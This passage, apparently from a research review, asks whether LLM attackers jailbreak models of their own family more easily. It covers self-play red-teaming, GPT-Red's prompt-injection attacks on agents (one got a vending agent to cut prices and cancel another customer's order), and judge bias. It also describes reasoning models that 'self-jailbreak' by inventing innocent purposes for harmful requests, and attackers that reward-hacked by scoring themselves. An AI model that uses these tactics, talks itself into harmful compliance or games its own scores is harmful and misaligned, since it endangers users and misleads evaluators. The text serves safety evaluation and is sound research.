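where 1.54 is the expected value of the highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. Let s be 30 percentage points, and suppose Blandfort and Pawar's correlations held for jailbreak prompts. The attacker would gain 12.5 points against its own copy and 11.6 against another model. It would choose prompts that suit its own weaknesses, but nearly all of them would suit other models too, leaving self-attack an advantage of 0.9 points.

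An attacker also has to write the drafts, which may be harder than ranking them. In one test, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to write questions that it would refuse. This produced far fewer usable questions than generating candidates from a few examples and keeping those that passed the same screening rule. A self-attacker instead has to write requests that its copy will accept, but the result suggests that trying many prompts may work better than relying on the model's knowledge of its own limits.

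In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested models on arguments they had written themselves, using wrong answers instead of harmful requests. Each of seven models wrote ten-sentence arguments for incorrect answers to multiple-choice exam questions. In a fresh session, a model that had answered correctly read an argument and answered again. Models abandoned the correct answer 50.2% of the time after reading their own arguments and 48.6% after reading other models'.

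Every model served once as source and once as target for every other model, so differences in general persuasiveness and stability cancel in these averages. The remaining self-advantage is 1.6 percentage points. Converting each target's averages to logits reverses the sign, with self-written arguments doing about 0.06 logits worse. Both differences are close to zero. The identity of the target explained 76.7% of the variance in how often models changed their answers, while the source explained 12.0%.

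Nikeghbal and colleagues found that whether a model was told it had written an argument influenced its answers more than whether it actually had. Labeling the same text as the model's own made it change its answer 7.1 percentage points more often on average. A self-attack test should therefore label the source of messages the same way for every attacker.

In their study, Llama 3.1 8B's reluctance to write arguments did not make it resistant to them. It declined to write 41% of the arguments, more than any other model, but changed its answer 97% of the time when it read the ones it had written.

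### What a stranger could also have

A self-attacker might use three kinds of information, and an unrelated attacker could have at least part of each.

| Information | Could a stranger have it? | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge of its own limits | Yes, for limits that AI models have in common or that records of the target reveal | Compare first messages, before any feedback |
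| Style or vocabulary in common with the target | Partly, by imitating the target's published answers | Have a third model paraphrase every attack |
| Feedback gathered during the attack | Yes, with the same access and number of queries | Give all attackers equal feedback, or none |

Stored knowledge counts as privileged self-knowledge only if an outsider could not learn it from the target's record. Kritz and colleagues found that J2 attackers achieved little before they interacted with the target, which suggests that most of their success came from feedback.

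The evidence on style is less clear. According to Blandfort and Pawar, software can identify with high accuracy which model wrote a text, but studies disagree on whether models can recognise their own writing. Familiar wording may affect a target model even if the model doesn't recognise the writing as its own. In the *Who Flips?* experiment, arguments kept the style of the model that wrote them but had almost no extra effect on that model, although style could matter more in a request that a model has learned to refuse.

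### Reasoning models that talk themselves into complying

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) use the term "self-jailbreaking" for cases where a model reasons its way to complying with a plainly harmful request, for example by inventing an innocent purpose that the user never mentioned. Unlike in the self-attacks described earlier, nobody is trying to jailbreak the model.

Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in models trained on harmless material to reason about mathematics, code or science. On 313 harmful requests, the original models complied less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning versions 60% to 95% of the time. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the reasoning versions' compliant responses included at least one sentence in which the model justified complying. In more than 85% of these self-jailbreaking cases, the model had already recognised in its reasoning that the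 request was harmful or illegal.

A justification can appear without causing the answer, so Yong and Bach stopped a model at a justifying sentence and regenerated that sentence until it contained no justification. A measure of compliance based on the model's internal activity rose by 3.1 after the original sentences and fell by 0.2 after the replacements. The justifications therefore changed the model's internal state in the expected direction. Successes in which no such sentence appeared must have other causes.

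This behaviour makes it harder to attribute a successful jailbreak to the attacker. The table gives success rates for the reasoning model s1.1-7B and for a version also trained on 50 examples of reasoning about safety.

| | Plain request | Three standard attacks |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 80.2% | 85.4–92.1% |
| With safety examples | 4.9% | 14.3–16.8% |

An attacker succeeds on 85% of requests against s1.1-7B, but the model would have complied with 80% of them without an attack. Against the safer version, a success rate of only 14% reflects a larger contribution from the attacker: 9.4 percentage points compared with 5.2, or 1.2 logits compared with 0.4. A tester should therefore also send the plain requests, with the same number of attempts, and report both rates.

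In the additive model, a target's tendency to talk itself into complying is part of its weakness, b<sub>j</sub>, if that tendency is equally strong against every attacker. It would contribute to a family effect if a related attacker's messages were more likely to trigger the target's justifications. A tester could check for this by comparing how often justifications appear in the target's reasoning under related and unrelated attackers. The comparison would need to include failed attacks, because the safer model still produced justifications in about 37% of its safe responses.

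### Whether a model's justifications work best on their author

If models were especially receptive to their own arguments, a reasoning model's justifications for complying should work best on that model. Yong and Bach took such justifications from s1.1-7B and added them to harmful requests sent to other models. The justifications got past the refusals of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which s1.1-7B was trained, and also worked on safety-trained models from other families.

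The justifications can therefore work on models other than the one that wrote them. The experiment can't show whether they work better on that model or its relatives than on unrelated models, because one model wrote all of them. If they succeeded more often on the Qwen model than on a Llama model, the Qwen model might be more susceptible to justifications from any model. Testing them on s1.1-7B itself would not help much, since it already complies with most plain requests.

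Yong and Bach already have the models for a better test. They trained a Llama 3 8B model on the same reasoning data as s1.1-7B, and it complied with 81.7% of the harmful requests, close to s1.1-7B's rate. They could collect justifications from both reasoning models and test each set on the original Qwen and Llama models, using the same requests and number of sentences. Comparing the two same-family pairings with the two cross-family pairings would then show whether justifications work better within a family, although a test with only two families could detect only a large advantage.

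## Attackers trained against their own family

Without special training, models seem poor at identifying which messages would jailbreak their own copies, but an attacker can learn this through practice. Researchers increasingly train attackers by self-play, in which an attacker and one or more targets, called defenders, improve against each other. The two sides often come from the same model family. Success rates measured after self-play are harder to interpret, because the defender has already learned from the attacker that tests it.

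### How self-play works

Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, is a simple example. In each round, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request. The rewrite should keep a harmful request's intent while making it more likely to get past the defender, or make a harmless request look suspicious. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning. WildGuard, the classifier that Chang and colleagues also used, labels whether the rewritten request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

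The attacker earns a reward when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and the defender earns one for avoiding both. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely in each role before the next round begins. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues describe the core of this game as

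$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A,y_D)\right]$$

where π<sub>A</sub> and π<sub>D</sub> are the strategies of the attacker and defender, y<sub>A</sub> is the attacker's message and y<sub>D</sub> is the answer. The score r is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one. They prove that the defender is safe against every possible message if the game reaches an equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. If some message still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and hold the score at −1. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the game would not have been at equilibrium.

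This guarantee would cover attackers from any family, but it assumes that the attacker can switch to any message that works. A real attacker writes only some kinds of message, and if it never writes the kind that would break the defender, training can converge without fixing that weakness. The proof also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

### How the two sides are related

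In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) does the same, so every update trains the same weights to both attack and defend better. A single model needs less memory than two. Liu and colleagues also argue that a single model can find and correct its own blind spots instead of overfitting to an outside attacker. But Perez and colleagues warned that an attacker has blind spots too. The supplied requests give Self-RedTeam a range of topics, but the attacker chooses the tactics. Sharing weights can also carry refusals into the attacking role, which probably explains why the Llama attacker described earlier declined about a quarter of its attacks.

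Other researchers separate the roles. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) gives the attacker and defender separate adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the same frozen model. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B defender against Qwen2.5 attackers with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They gave the attacker a head start so that the defender would not dominate.

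In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained four attackers and four defenders, all built on one base model. They warn that a single attacker-defender pair tends to settle on one strategy, after which both models stop learning. Self-play can also use models from different families. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) pairs a Qwen2.5-14B attacker with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

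Researchers could measure the effect of a shared model family by training one copy of a defender against an attacker from its own family and another copy against an equally capable attacker from a different family, then attacking both copies with the same outside models. Liu and colleagues instead compared self-play with training on a fixed set of prompts.

### GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5. They trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. The defenders were past OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5, so the attacker began as a copy of one of its opponents.

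In a typical round, the defender does a task for a user, such as searching the web, and GPT-Red may alter one thing the defender reads. GPT-Red can try drafts on the defender and see the results, often including the probabilities the defender assigned to each token. It then submits a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.

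The variety of defenders affected what attackers learned. In early experiments with one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Another early attacker faced nine frozen defenders and learned to adjust to individual models within OpenAI's own line, so the attacks it found against one did not always work on the others. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker did well mainly against that defender and worse against others.

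Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people by recreating a 2025 prompt-injection competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. Part of GPT-Red's lead came from repeated access to the target. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's extra training, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack unaided, and much better when it could test drafts first.

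GPT-5.5 is a useful control because GPT-Red started from its weights, so the two are about equally related to any other OpenAI model. Both also attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten data-theft tasks. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. GPT-Red's additional training accounts for this difference, since both models are about equally related to the target.

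It is unclear whether GPT-Red's skill is specific to OpenAI's models, because every target model that Wallace and colleagues name is from OpenAI. GPT-Red did break a vending-machine agent built by another company, Andon Labs, after practising on a simulation. It got the agent to lower a price, order an expensive item for resale at 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. But the paper does not name the model behind the agent, which may also be from OpenAI.

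A direct test would run GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 against OpenAI models held out from training and against Claude and Gemini models. If training raised attack success by two logits against the OpenAI models but only one against equally robust Claude and Gemini models, half of the gain would be specific to OpenAI's models.

GPT-Red's results also provide little evidence about the jailbreaks that HarmBench measures. Its training included attempts to obtain forbidden help, but Wallace and colleagues note that it was trained less on these content-policy jailbreaks, on multi-turn attacks and on tasks involving images. It was compared with people only on prompt injection.

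### What a falling success rate means

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red to test it. OpenAI's announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation rather than through a web page or file. On OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. The announcement does not name the older model, which may not have been GPT-5.5.

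These improvements combine general robustness with adaptation to one attacker. A defender trained against one attacker may have learned to resist the tactics that attacker uses most while remaining vulnerable to others. Testers can estimate each part by also testing the defender against held-out attackers, which were not used to train it. The table gives an invented example.

| Attacker | Success before training | Success after training | Fall in logits |
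|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker used in training | 60% | 5% | 3.35 |
| An untrained relative of that attacker | 50% | 15% | 1.73 |
| An unrelated attacker | 50% | 30% | 0.85 |

The unrelated attacker's result suggests that 0.85 logits of the fall reflect general robustness. A further 0.89 extends only to the training attacker's family, and the remaining 1.62 are specific to the training attacker. A developer who tested only with that attacker would report a success rate of 5%, although an unrelated attacker could still succeed on 30% of requests.

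Training a defender against a relative can therefore create a family penalty where none existed. The related attacker's success fell by 0.89 logits more than the unrelated attacker's, even though neither attacker's kinship to the defender changed. Anyone who estimates g, the family effect, from models trained this way would attribute the effect of the defender's training history to kinship. Researchers need to record which models helped train each target, as well as its family.

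The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If the attacker keeps training after the defender stops, it may learn weaknesses specific to that defender, and its success rate will then overstate the danger from other attackers of similar ability.

Training scores cannot replace a separate test. Pahwa and colleagues point out that a defender's reward keeps rising if the attacker stops improving, so they tracked progress with an external attacker and with opponents from earlier in training.

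*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) also reports a misleading training score. After each late update, the defender scored perfectly, favouring the approved answer over the rejected one more strongly than the original model did in all of the last 20 training pairs. Yet 57% to 65% of the training attacks still succeeded near the end, about the same as the 51% to 67% against a defender that had received no training. The experiment used one random seed and only about 12 optimisation steps per update, so longer training might have helped more.

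### GPT-5.6 against attacks left out of its training

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of material they had kept out of its training. They split a set of GPT-Red's attacks, training the model on the weaker half and testing it on the stronger half. They also held back some datasets and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case.

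These tests show that the defence extends to stronger attacks and new tasks, but GPT-Red was still the attacker. GPT-Red also wrote the new attacks against GPT-5.6 in the recreated competition, where fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded on average. Against one class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6, but that tactic was already known, and a different attacker might use others.

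Human attacks provide a check from outside the family. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 had resisted all the attacks in the 2025 competition's dataset. But people wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and could not revise them in response to its answers. A harder test would let people, or an unrelated attacker, query GPT-5.6 and refine their attacks as GPT-Red did.

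GPT-5.1 had robustness training, but not against strong automated red-teamers such as GPT-Red. Later models were trained against earlier versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Comparing GPT-5.6 with the other models trained this way therefore doesn't show the full effect of that training.

### Self-RedTeam against outside attacks

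Liu and colleagues tested their defenders on existing collections of attacks. The table gives the success rates for Qwen2.5-14B. Both trained versions also had ordinary conversation in their training.

| Collection of attacks | Original model | Trained on fixed prompts | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
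| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Self-play did better on three of the four collections. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it did better on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest and about the same on the other two. The results support training on fresh, model-written attacks, but they do not show that the attacker should be related to the defender. Self-play also gave the defender 50% more training examples, which could explain some of its advantage.

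Liu and colleagues then used X-Teaming, PAIR and AutoDAN, three methods that search for new attacks. AutoDAN evolves its attacks by repeatedly selecting and recombining them. The table gives success rates before and after self-play.

| Defender | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
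| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

All nine rates fell, so the defenders learned more than how to beat their own training attacker. But they improved much less than the training results suggest. Late in self-play, the defender gave harmless answers in nearly every round, yet X-Teaming still jailbroke the trained models on 62% to 80% of requests.

Part of that gap comes from the attack budget. A training round gives the attacker one message, while X-Teaming could try ten plans per request over three turns. But even if each plan had an independent 5% chance of success, ten would break the defender on only 40% of requests. The models were probably also weaker against multi-turn conversations than against the single messages they were trained on.

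The improvement varied by test. For the 7B model, attack success fell by 1.9 logits on WildJailbreak, which had also supplied the training requests, compared with 0.9 for AutoDAN, 0.7 for PAIR and 0.6 for X-Teaming. This X-Teaming result is especially uncertain because the test used 50 requests, so the fall from 88% to 80% amounts to four requests and could easily be due to chance.

X-Teaming also doesn't cleanly test the defenders against an attacker from outside their family. GPT-4o planned the attacks, but Qwen2.5-32B carried them out, and the defenders in the table are Qwen2.5 models. An attacker can be new to the defender and still belong to the same family, like the second attacker in the invented example.

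*Reflections and Fragments* has the same limitation, because its trained defenders faced an untrained copy of the model they were built from. Training the defender reduced attack success from 17.0% to 7.7% for Qwen and from 63.0% to 48.5% for Gemma. The trained Qwen attacker succeeded 29.0% of the time against the untrained defender. If both gains were general, the trained attacker should break the trained defender about 14% of the time. A lower rate would suggest that the defender had adapted to its training partner, and a higher rate would suggest that the attacker had. An appendix compares all four combinations of trained and untrained attackers and defenders, using an attack adapted from PAIR.

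In Pahwa and colleagues' work on code security, a trained defender's advantage shrank on unfamiliar software. Their attacker hid weaknesses in software changes, and the defender had to find them. On the application used for training, the defender's accuracy was 15.8 percentage points higher than that of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received no such training. On four unfamiliar applications, its lead was 4.4 points. Because the test changed the software and not just the attacker, it illustrates specialisation in general rather than adaptation to a model from the same family.

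### Whether practice makes an attacker too narrow

Attackers can also specialise. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker by self-play and another against a fixed defender, then used GPT-4o to classify about 250 attacks from each by tactic. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used its most common tactic in 29.8%. An attacker that relies mostly on one tactic gives a poor estimate of robustness, because a defender can block it by learning one defence.

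Self-play does not always keep attacks varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attacks became less varied during their training, and two techniques meant to preserve variety did not solve the problem. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, one tactic's share of the attacks used to train the defender rose from 16% to 56% in six rounds, even though the defender was also learning.

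Attackers trained against one target can still work against others. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained Qwen attackers against GPT-4.1 and tested them on unfamiliar Phi, Llama and Gemma models. They report that the attackers generalised well, and that training against a relatively strong defender made attacks more effective on unfamiliar models. None of these targets were Qwen models, so the attackers did not need a target from their own family to learn attacks or to transfer them. The TRACE attackers described earlier also transferred to new models.

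In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen attacker against a version of the target that rarely refused, then a series of stricter versions, and finally the original. This gave the attacker early successes to learn from. After training on eight harmful requests, it succeeded in an average of 44.2% of attempts at 39 new ones against a Gemma target, compared with 7.0% for an attacker trained only on the original model. Against gpt-oss-120b, the curriculum gave no such advantage (54.3% compared with 56.4%).

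The attacker in that study was not related to either target, but the opponents it practiced against were. The main results cover new requests but not new targets, so they do not show whether practicing against a target's relatives teaches a general skill or one specific to that target.

An unrelated attacker can also adapt during the test. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen attacker update its weights between groups of attempts, resetting them for each request and target. It succeeded on 72.4% of HarmBench requests, averaged over four targets from other families and three ways of generating attacks. The same attacker with fixed weights reached 55.9% with the same 120 attempts, so the weight updates added about 0.7 logits.

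Testing with a frozen held-out attacker may therefore overstate a trained defender's robustness. A stricter test would let an unrelated attacker adapt separately to the finished defender and to the original model, with the same budget for each, and compare its success against the two.

### Why developers train their own attackers

A developer can give an attacker access that outsiders lack. GPT-Red received full records of how a defender responded, often with token probabilities, and could train against models before their release. A developer can also build the attacker from its strongest model with the refusals removed.

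OpenAI reports that its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 included more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in A100 equivalents, of automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. That is equivalent to running 1,000 A100s for about 29 days. Liu and colleagues' training runs were much smaller, taking two to four hours on four newer processors. In addition to its own attackers, OpenAI used human experts and external testers.

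A more capable attacker can be the better choice for finding failures even if being related to the target makes it somewhat less effective. On Panfilov and colleagues' median line, an attacker with a capability advantage of 0.5 logits over another should have about 0.87 logits more attack success, so it would still be more successful if its relation to the target reduced that by 0.3 logits. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that removing a model's refusals does not by itself make the model a good attacker, so training may matter even when a capable, willing model is available.

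Most of these advantages depend on the developer's resources rather than on the attacker and defender being from the same family. A developer could give an open-weight model from another family the same access and training, then keep its attacks out of the defender's training data. This would provide a strong held-out attacker, although the open-weight model might start out less capable than the developer's own. The developer could still use the same-family attacker to generate training data, and use the held-out one to measure how much of the defender's improvement carries over to an unrelated attacker.

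## Judges from the same family as the attacker or target

If the judge is from the same family as the attacker or the target, its mistakes can make a family effect appear where none exists, or hide a real one.

### How far the judge can move a success rate

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The other two judges were a trained classifier and a Qwen3 model with written scoring instructions. One type of attack, based on translation, succeeded 96.0% of the time under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge. Many targets neither refused nor helped. Of 50 answers that the researchers reviewed from one model, 31 only translated the request back into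 English.

No method was always the strictest. On a different attack, the classifier found no successes at all, while the Qwen3 judge found 37.3%.

The study also includes a self-attack, in which the target rewrites the request and checks its own answers for refusals. The table compares the self-attack with PAIR on the target Qwen3-8B. Vicuna-13B wrote the attacks for PAIR.

| Attack on Qwen3-8B | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
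|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attack | 100% | 8% | 4% |
| PAIR | 90% | 34% | 20% |

The self-attack looks stronger than PAIR under keyword matching and weaker under the other two methods. The two attacks had different budgets (up to 25 answers for the self-attack and nine for PAIR), so the table doesn't measure a family effect. But it shows that changing the judge can reverse a comparison between a self-attack and an attack by another model.

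### Why kinship could bias a judge in either direction

A judge related to the target may have the same standard for what counts as harmful. If both have been trained to treat a topic as acceptable, the judge will not flag answers that an unrelated judge would count as jailbreaks, and the measured attack success rate will be lower.

A preference for familiar text could raise the rate instead. Nguyen and colleagues' Qwen3 judge decides whether an answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

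$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is the rating for specificity and c is the rating for convincingness. A success needs a score above 0.5. An answer with two ratings of 3 fails, while one with a 3 and a 4 passes. A judge that finds its relatives' writing slightly more convincing will therefore count more of their borderline answers as jailbreaks.

Shared errors could also raise the rate. A target sometimes gives confident instructions that would not work, and a judge with the same gaps in its knowledge may accept them.

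### When the bias cancels and when it doesn't

How this affects g, the family effect, depends on how the tester assigns judges. In the earlier worked example with two families, the true rates gave a g of −0.14. Suppose judges miss a quarter of the successful jailbreaks of targets from their own family and make no other mistakes. The table compares using a single judge from family A with having each attacker score its own attacks.

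| Attacker and target | True rate | One judge from family A | Each attacker as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on A | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| A on B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B on A | 70% | 52.5% | 70% |
| B on B | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Estimated g | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.85 |

The single judge makes target A look more robust against both attackers, so most of its bias goes into the estimate of target weakness. A little remains in g because the bias changes the two logits by different amounts. When each attacker judges its own attacks, the judge shares the target's family exactly when the attacker does, so no analysis of those scores can separate judge bias from a real family penalty.

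### Evidence that judges favour their relatives

In studies of answer quality, Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that some models favour their own outputs, and Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that judges also favour models that behave similarly to themselves.

Awuni and colleagues measured how much judges prefer answers from other models in their own family, with no judge scoring its own answers. Judges supported their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than judges from other families did. Llama judges showed the smallest preference and Gemma judges the largest. Adjusting for human ratings of the answers barely changed the effect, so better answers are unlikely to explain it. Familiarity may explain part of it. On average, judges gave each token in an answer from their own family about twice the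 probability they gave tokens in other answers, and adjusting for this shrank the effect by 61%. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges rank answers from their own exact model higher than other judges do.

These studies asked judges to compare or rank answers by quality. A jailbreak judge usually scores one answer at a time against a rule, which may leave it less room to favor its own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, checked whether judges gave models from their own family lower failure rates and found no strong pattern.

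*MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests models as mental health counsellors, also reports no sign of favouritism, but its evidence is weaker. GPT-4o-mini labelled the harmful answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite relabelled them. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of GPT-3.5's answers and 61.9% of Gemini 2.5's. These rates don't show which judge was more lenient. If each judge labelled its own family's answers more leniently, the two would disagree more often on both models' answers. A better test would compare the share of each model's answers that each judge labelled harmful.

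The appendix to *MJ* (2026) comes closer to jailbreak testing. A trained Qwen3 attacker attacked several targets, and three judges scored the results. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from the attacker's family, counted slightly more successes on average than the HarmBench classifier or WildGuard did, but the ranking of the targets was largely the same under all three judges. Because the average covers all targets, it can't show whether Qwen3Guard scores Qwen answers differently. No published jailbreak study appears to have crossed judge families with target families, as Awuni and colleagues did for answer quality.

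### Judges inside the attack loop

A judge inside the attack loop guides the attacker, and a final judge scores which attacks succeeded. In Panfilov and colleagues' main comparison, the unlocked attacker also served as the loop judge, and a separate HarmBench classifier scored the final results. The loop judge therefore came from the target's family in every same-family pair.

To see how much the judge in the attack loop matters, Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and changed only the judge. The success rate over 25 attempts barely changed, but the single prompt that the judge ranked highest succeeded more often when the judge had greater general ability. Better judges were better at choosing among the attacker's prompts, but they did not lead the attacker to write better ones.

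A loop judge from the same family as the attacker or target should therefore have little effect on success over 25 attempts, though it could affect a study that reports only the top-ranked prompt. The experiment used one attack method and two small attackers, and it varied the judges' ability rather than their family. The loop judge probably matters more when a low score ends a line of attack, as in TAP, or when the loop stops at the first apparent success.

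The loop judge also matters when the final judge sees only what the loop judge has flagged, as in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Qwen3.7 Max scored the tree search against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while the attacker, a newer Qwen model, scored its own search against Fable 5.1. A final panel of five judges confirmed 54.4% of the flagged successes for Opus 4.8, 59.9% for Fable 5 and 93.8% for Fable 5.1.

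The attacker may have been a more accurate judge than Qwen3.7 Max, or only a stricter one. If it was only stricter, the results understate how often tree search broke Fable 5.1, because the panel could remove false successes but could not recover jailbreaks that the loop judge had missed.

### Attackers that score themselves

In Kritz and colleagues' first J2 trials, attackers scored their own attempts and produced many false positives. After reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that the attackers were reward hacking, or getting high scores without doing the task. The researchers then made GPT-4o the loop judge and o3 the final judge. The instructions for o3 also cover attackers that fake a comment from a judge.

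The attacker still influenced when a run ended, because a run could stop once the attacker gave itself five out of five and found no room for improvement. An overconfident attacker might therefore stop at an attempt that o3 later rejected, which would lower the attacker's success rate.

GPT-4o and o3 are both OpenAI models, as were some of the attackers and targets. When o3 attacked a copy of itself, it was the attacker, target and final judge. It also judged its own attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it had the highest success rate of the J2 attackers. The final scoring rules refer to OpenAI's usage guidelines even when another company made the target, so an answer that breaks only Anthropic's rules might not count as a jailbreak.

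The small table from the February version, in which Gemini and Claude attacked themselves and each other, avoids this problem because the judge in that version was GPT-4o, which is from neither family.

### Judges that also took part

Of the three judges in Hagendorff and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was also a target. The third judge, GPT-4.1, comes from the same company as two other targets, GPT-4o and o4-mini. For four of the nine targets, the panel therefore included either the same model or another model from the same company.

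The judges' agreement averaged 0.883 by intraclass correlation, which gives credit for close scores, but 0.516 by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and in its basic form treats any two different scores as a disagreement. Kappa is probably the better guide here because an attack counted as successful only at the maximum harm score of 5, so a 4 and a 5 lead to opposite verdicts. Neither figure shows whether Gemini scored Gemini more leniently. Checking that would require each judge's scores for each target.

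### Errors that judges have in common

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four jailbreak judges with human labels on 6,642 answers. In a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%, accuracy depended on the target. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on answers from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on those from Gemma 27B.

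These figures understate how well judges do overall, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. That removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. On a different sample, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the same classifier matched human labels 82% of the time.

The HarmBench classifier is a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, so it came from the same family as some of the targets in Panfilov and colleagues' comparison. Bias in the classifier is still unlikely to explain why the Llama 2 targets looked so robust. An equally capable attacker succeeded against them at most 5% of the time, compared with 77% for the median target. The classifier would have had to miss more than nine in ten successful jailbreaks of those targets to produce that gap by itself.

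Judges also tend to fail on the same answers. Three of the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the other judges got wrong. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the human labels, which make every judge look wrong at once. Even so, agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right.

### Choosing and checking a judge

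The simplest remedy is to use a single judge from outside every tested family, as in the earlier test plan. The tester should check which base model that judge came from, since a safety classifier's name may not reveal it.

A panel drawn from several families reduces the influence of any one of them. The Claude red-team study used judges from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, and required four of the five to agree. The judges varied widely, with the OpenAI judge calling 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful and the Google judge only 20.0%. When the Google judge voted no, all four others had to vote yes, including a Qwen model from the same family as the attackers.

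The judges' model families matter as well as the number of judges. Kulshreshtha and colleagues took a majority vote of three judges, but two were Llama models, which together could outvote GPT-4o-mini.

Human labels can correct the errors that remain. If a judge wrongly accepts a share α of failed attacks and misses a share β of successful ones, a measured rate m corresponds to a true rate of

$$p=\frac{m-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

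Rahman and colleagues compared three judges with human labels on 279 conversations and estimated α at about 0.12 and β at about 0.15. Correcting for these error rates raises a measured rate of 65% to 73%, but it raises the 86% they measured for one Phi model to 101%. Chance could explain the excess over 100%, but the judge may also miss fewer jailbreaks on that target than it does on average. Correcting every pair with the same error rates would make such differences in the judge's accuracy look like differences in jailbreak rates between pairs.

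People should therefore label a sample from every attacker-target pair without knowing which models produced it. The sample has to include answers the judge rejected. Kulshreshtha and colleagues' reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the flagged successes they checked, but that figure doesn't measure how many jailbreaks the judges missed.

Suppose a pair has 200 answers, the judge accepts half of them, and people label 25 accepted and 25 rejected answers. If the judge is wrong on about 15% of each group, estimating its errors from the labels adds a standard error of about four percentage points to the corrected rate, about as much as testing only 200 requests does. At 50 labels per pair, comparing two attackers and two targets would take 200 labels, and the 144-pair plan described earlier would take 7,200. A laboratory running the larger plan could label more answers from the 24 self-attack and sibling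 pairs, because errors in those pairs affect the kinship estimates most.
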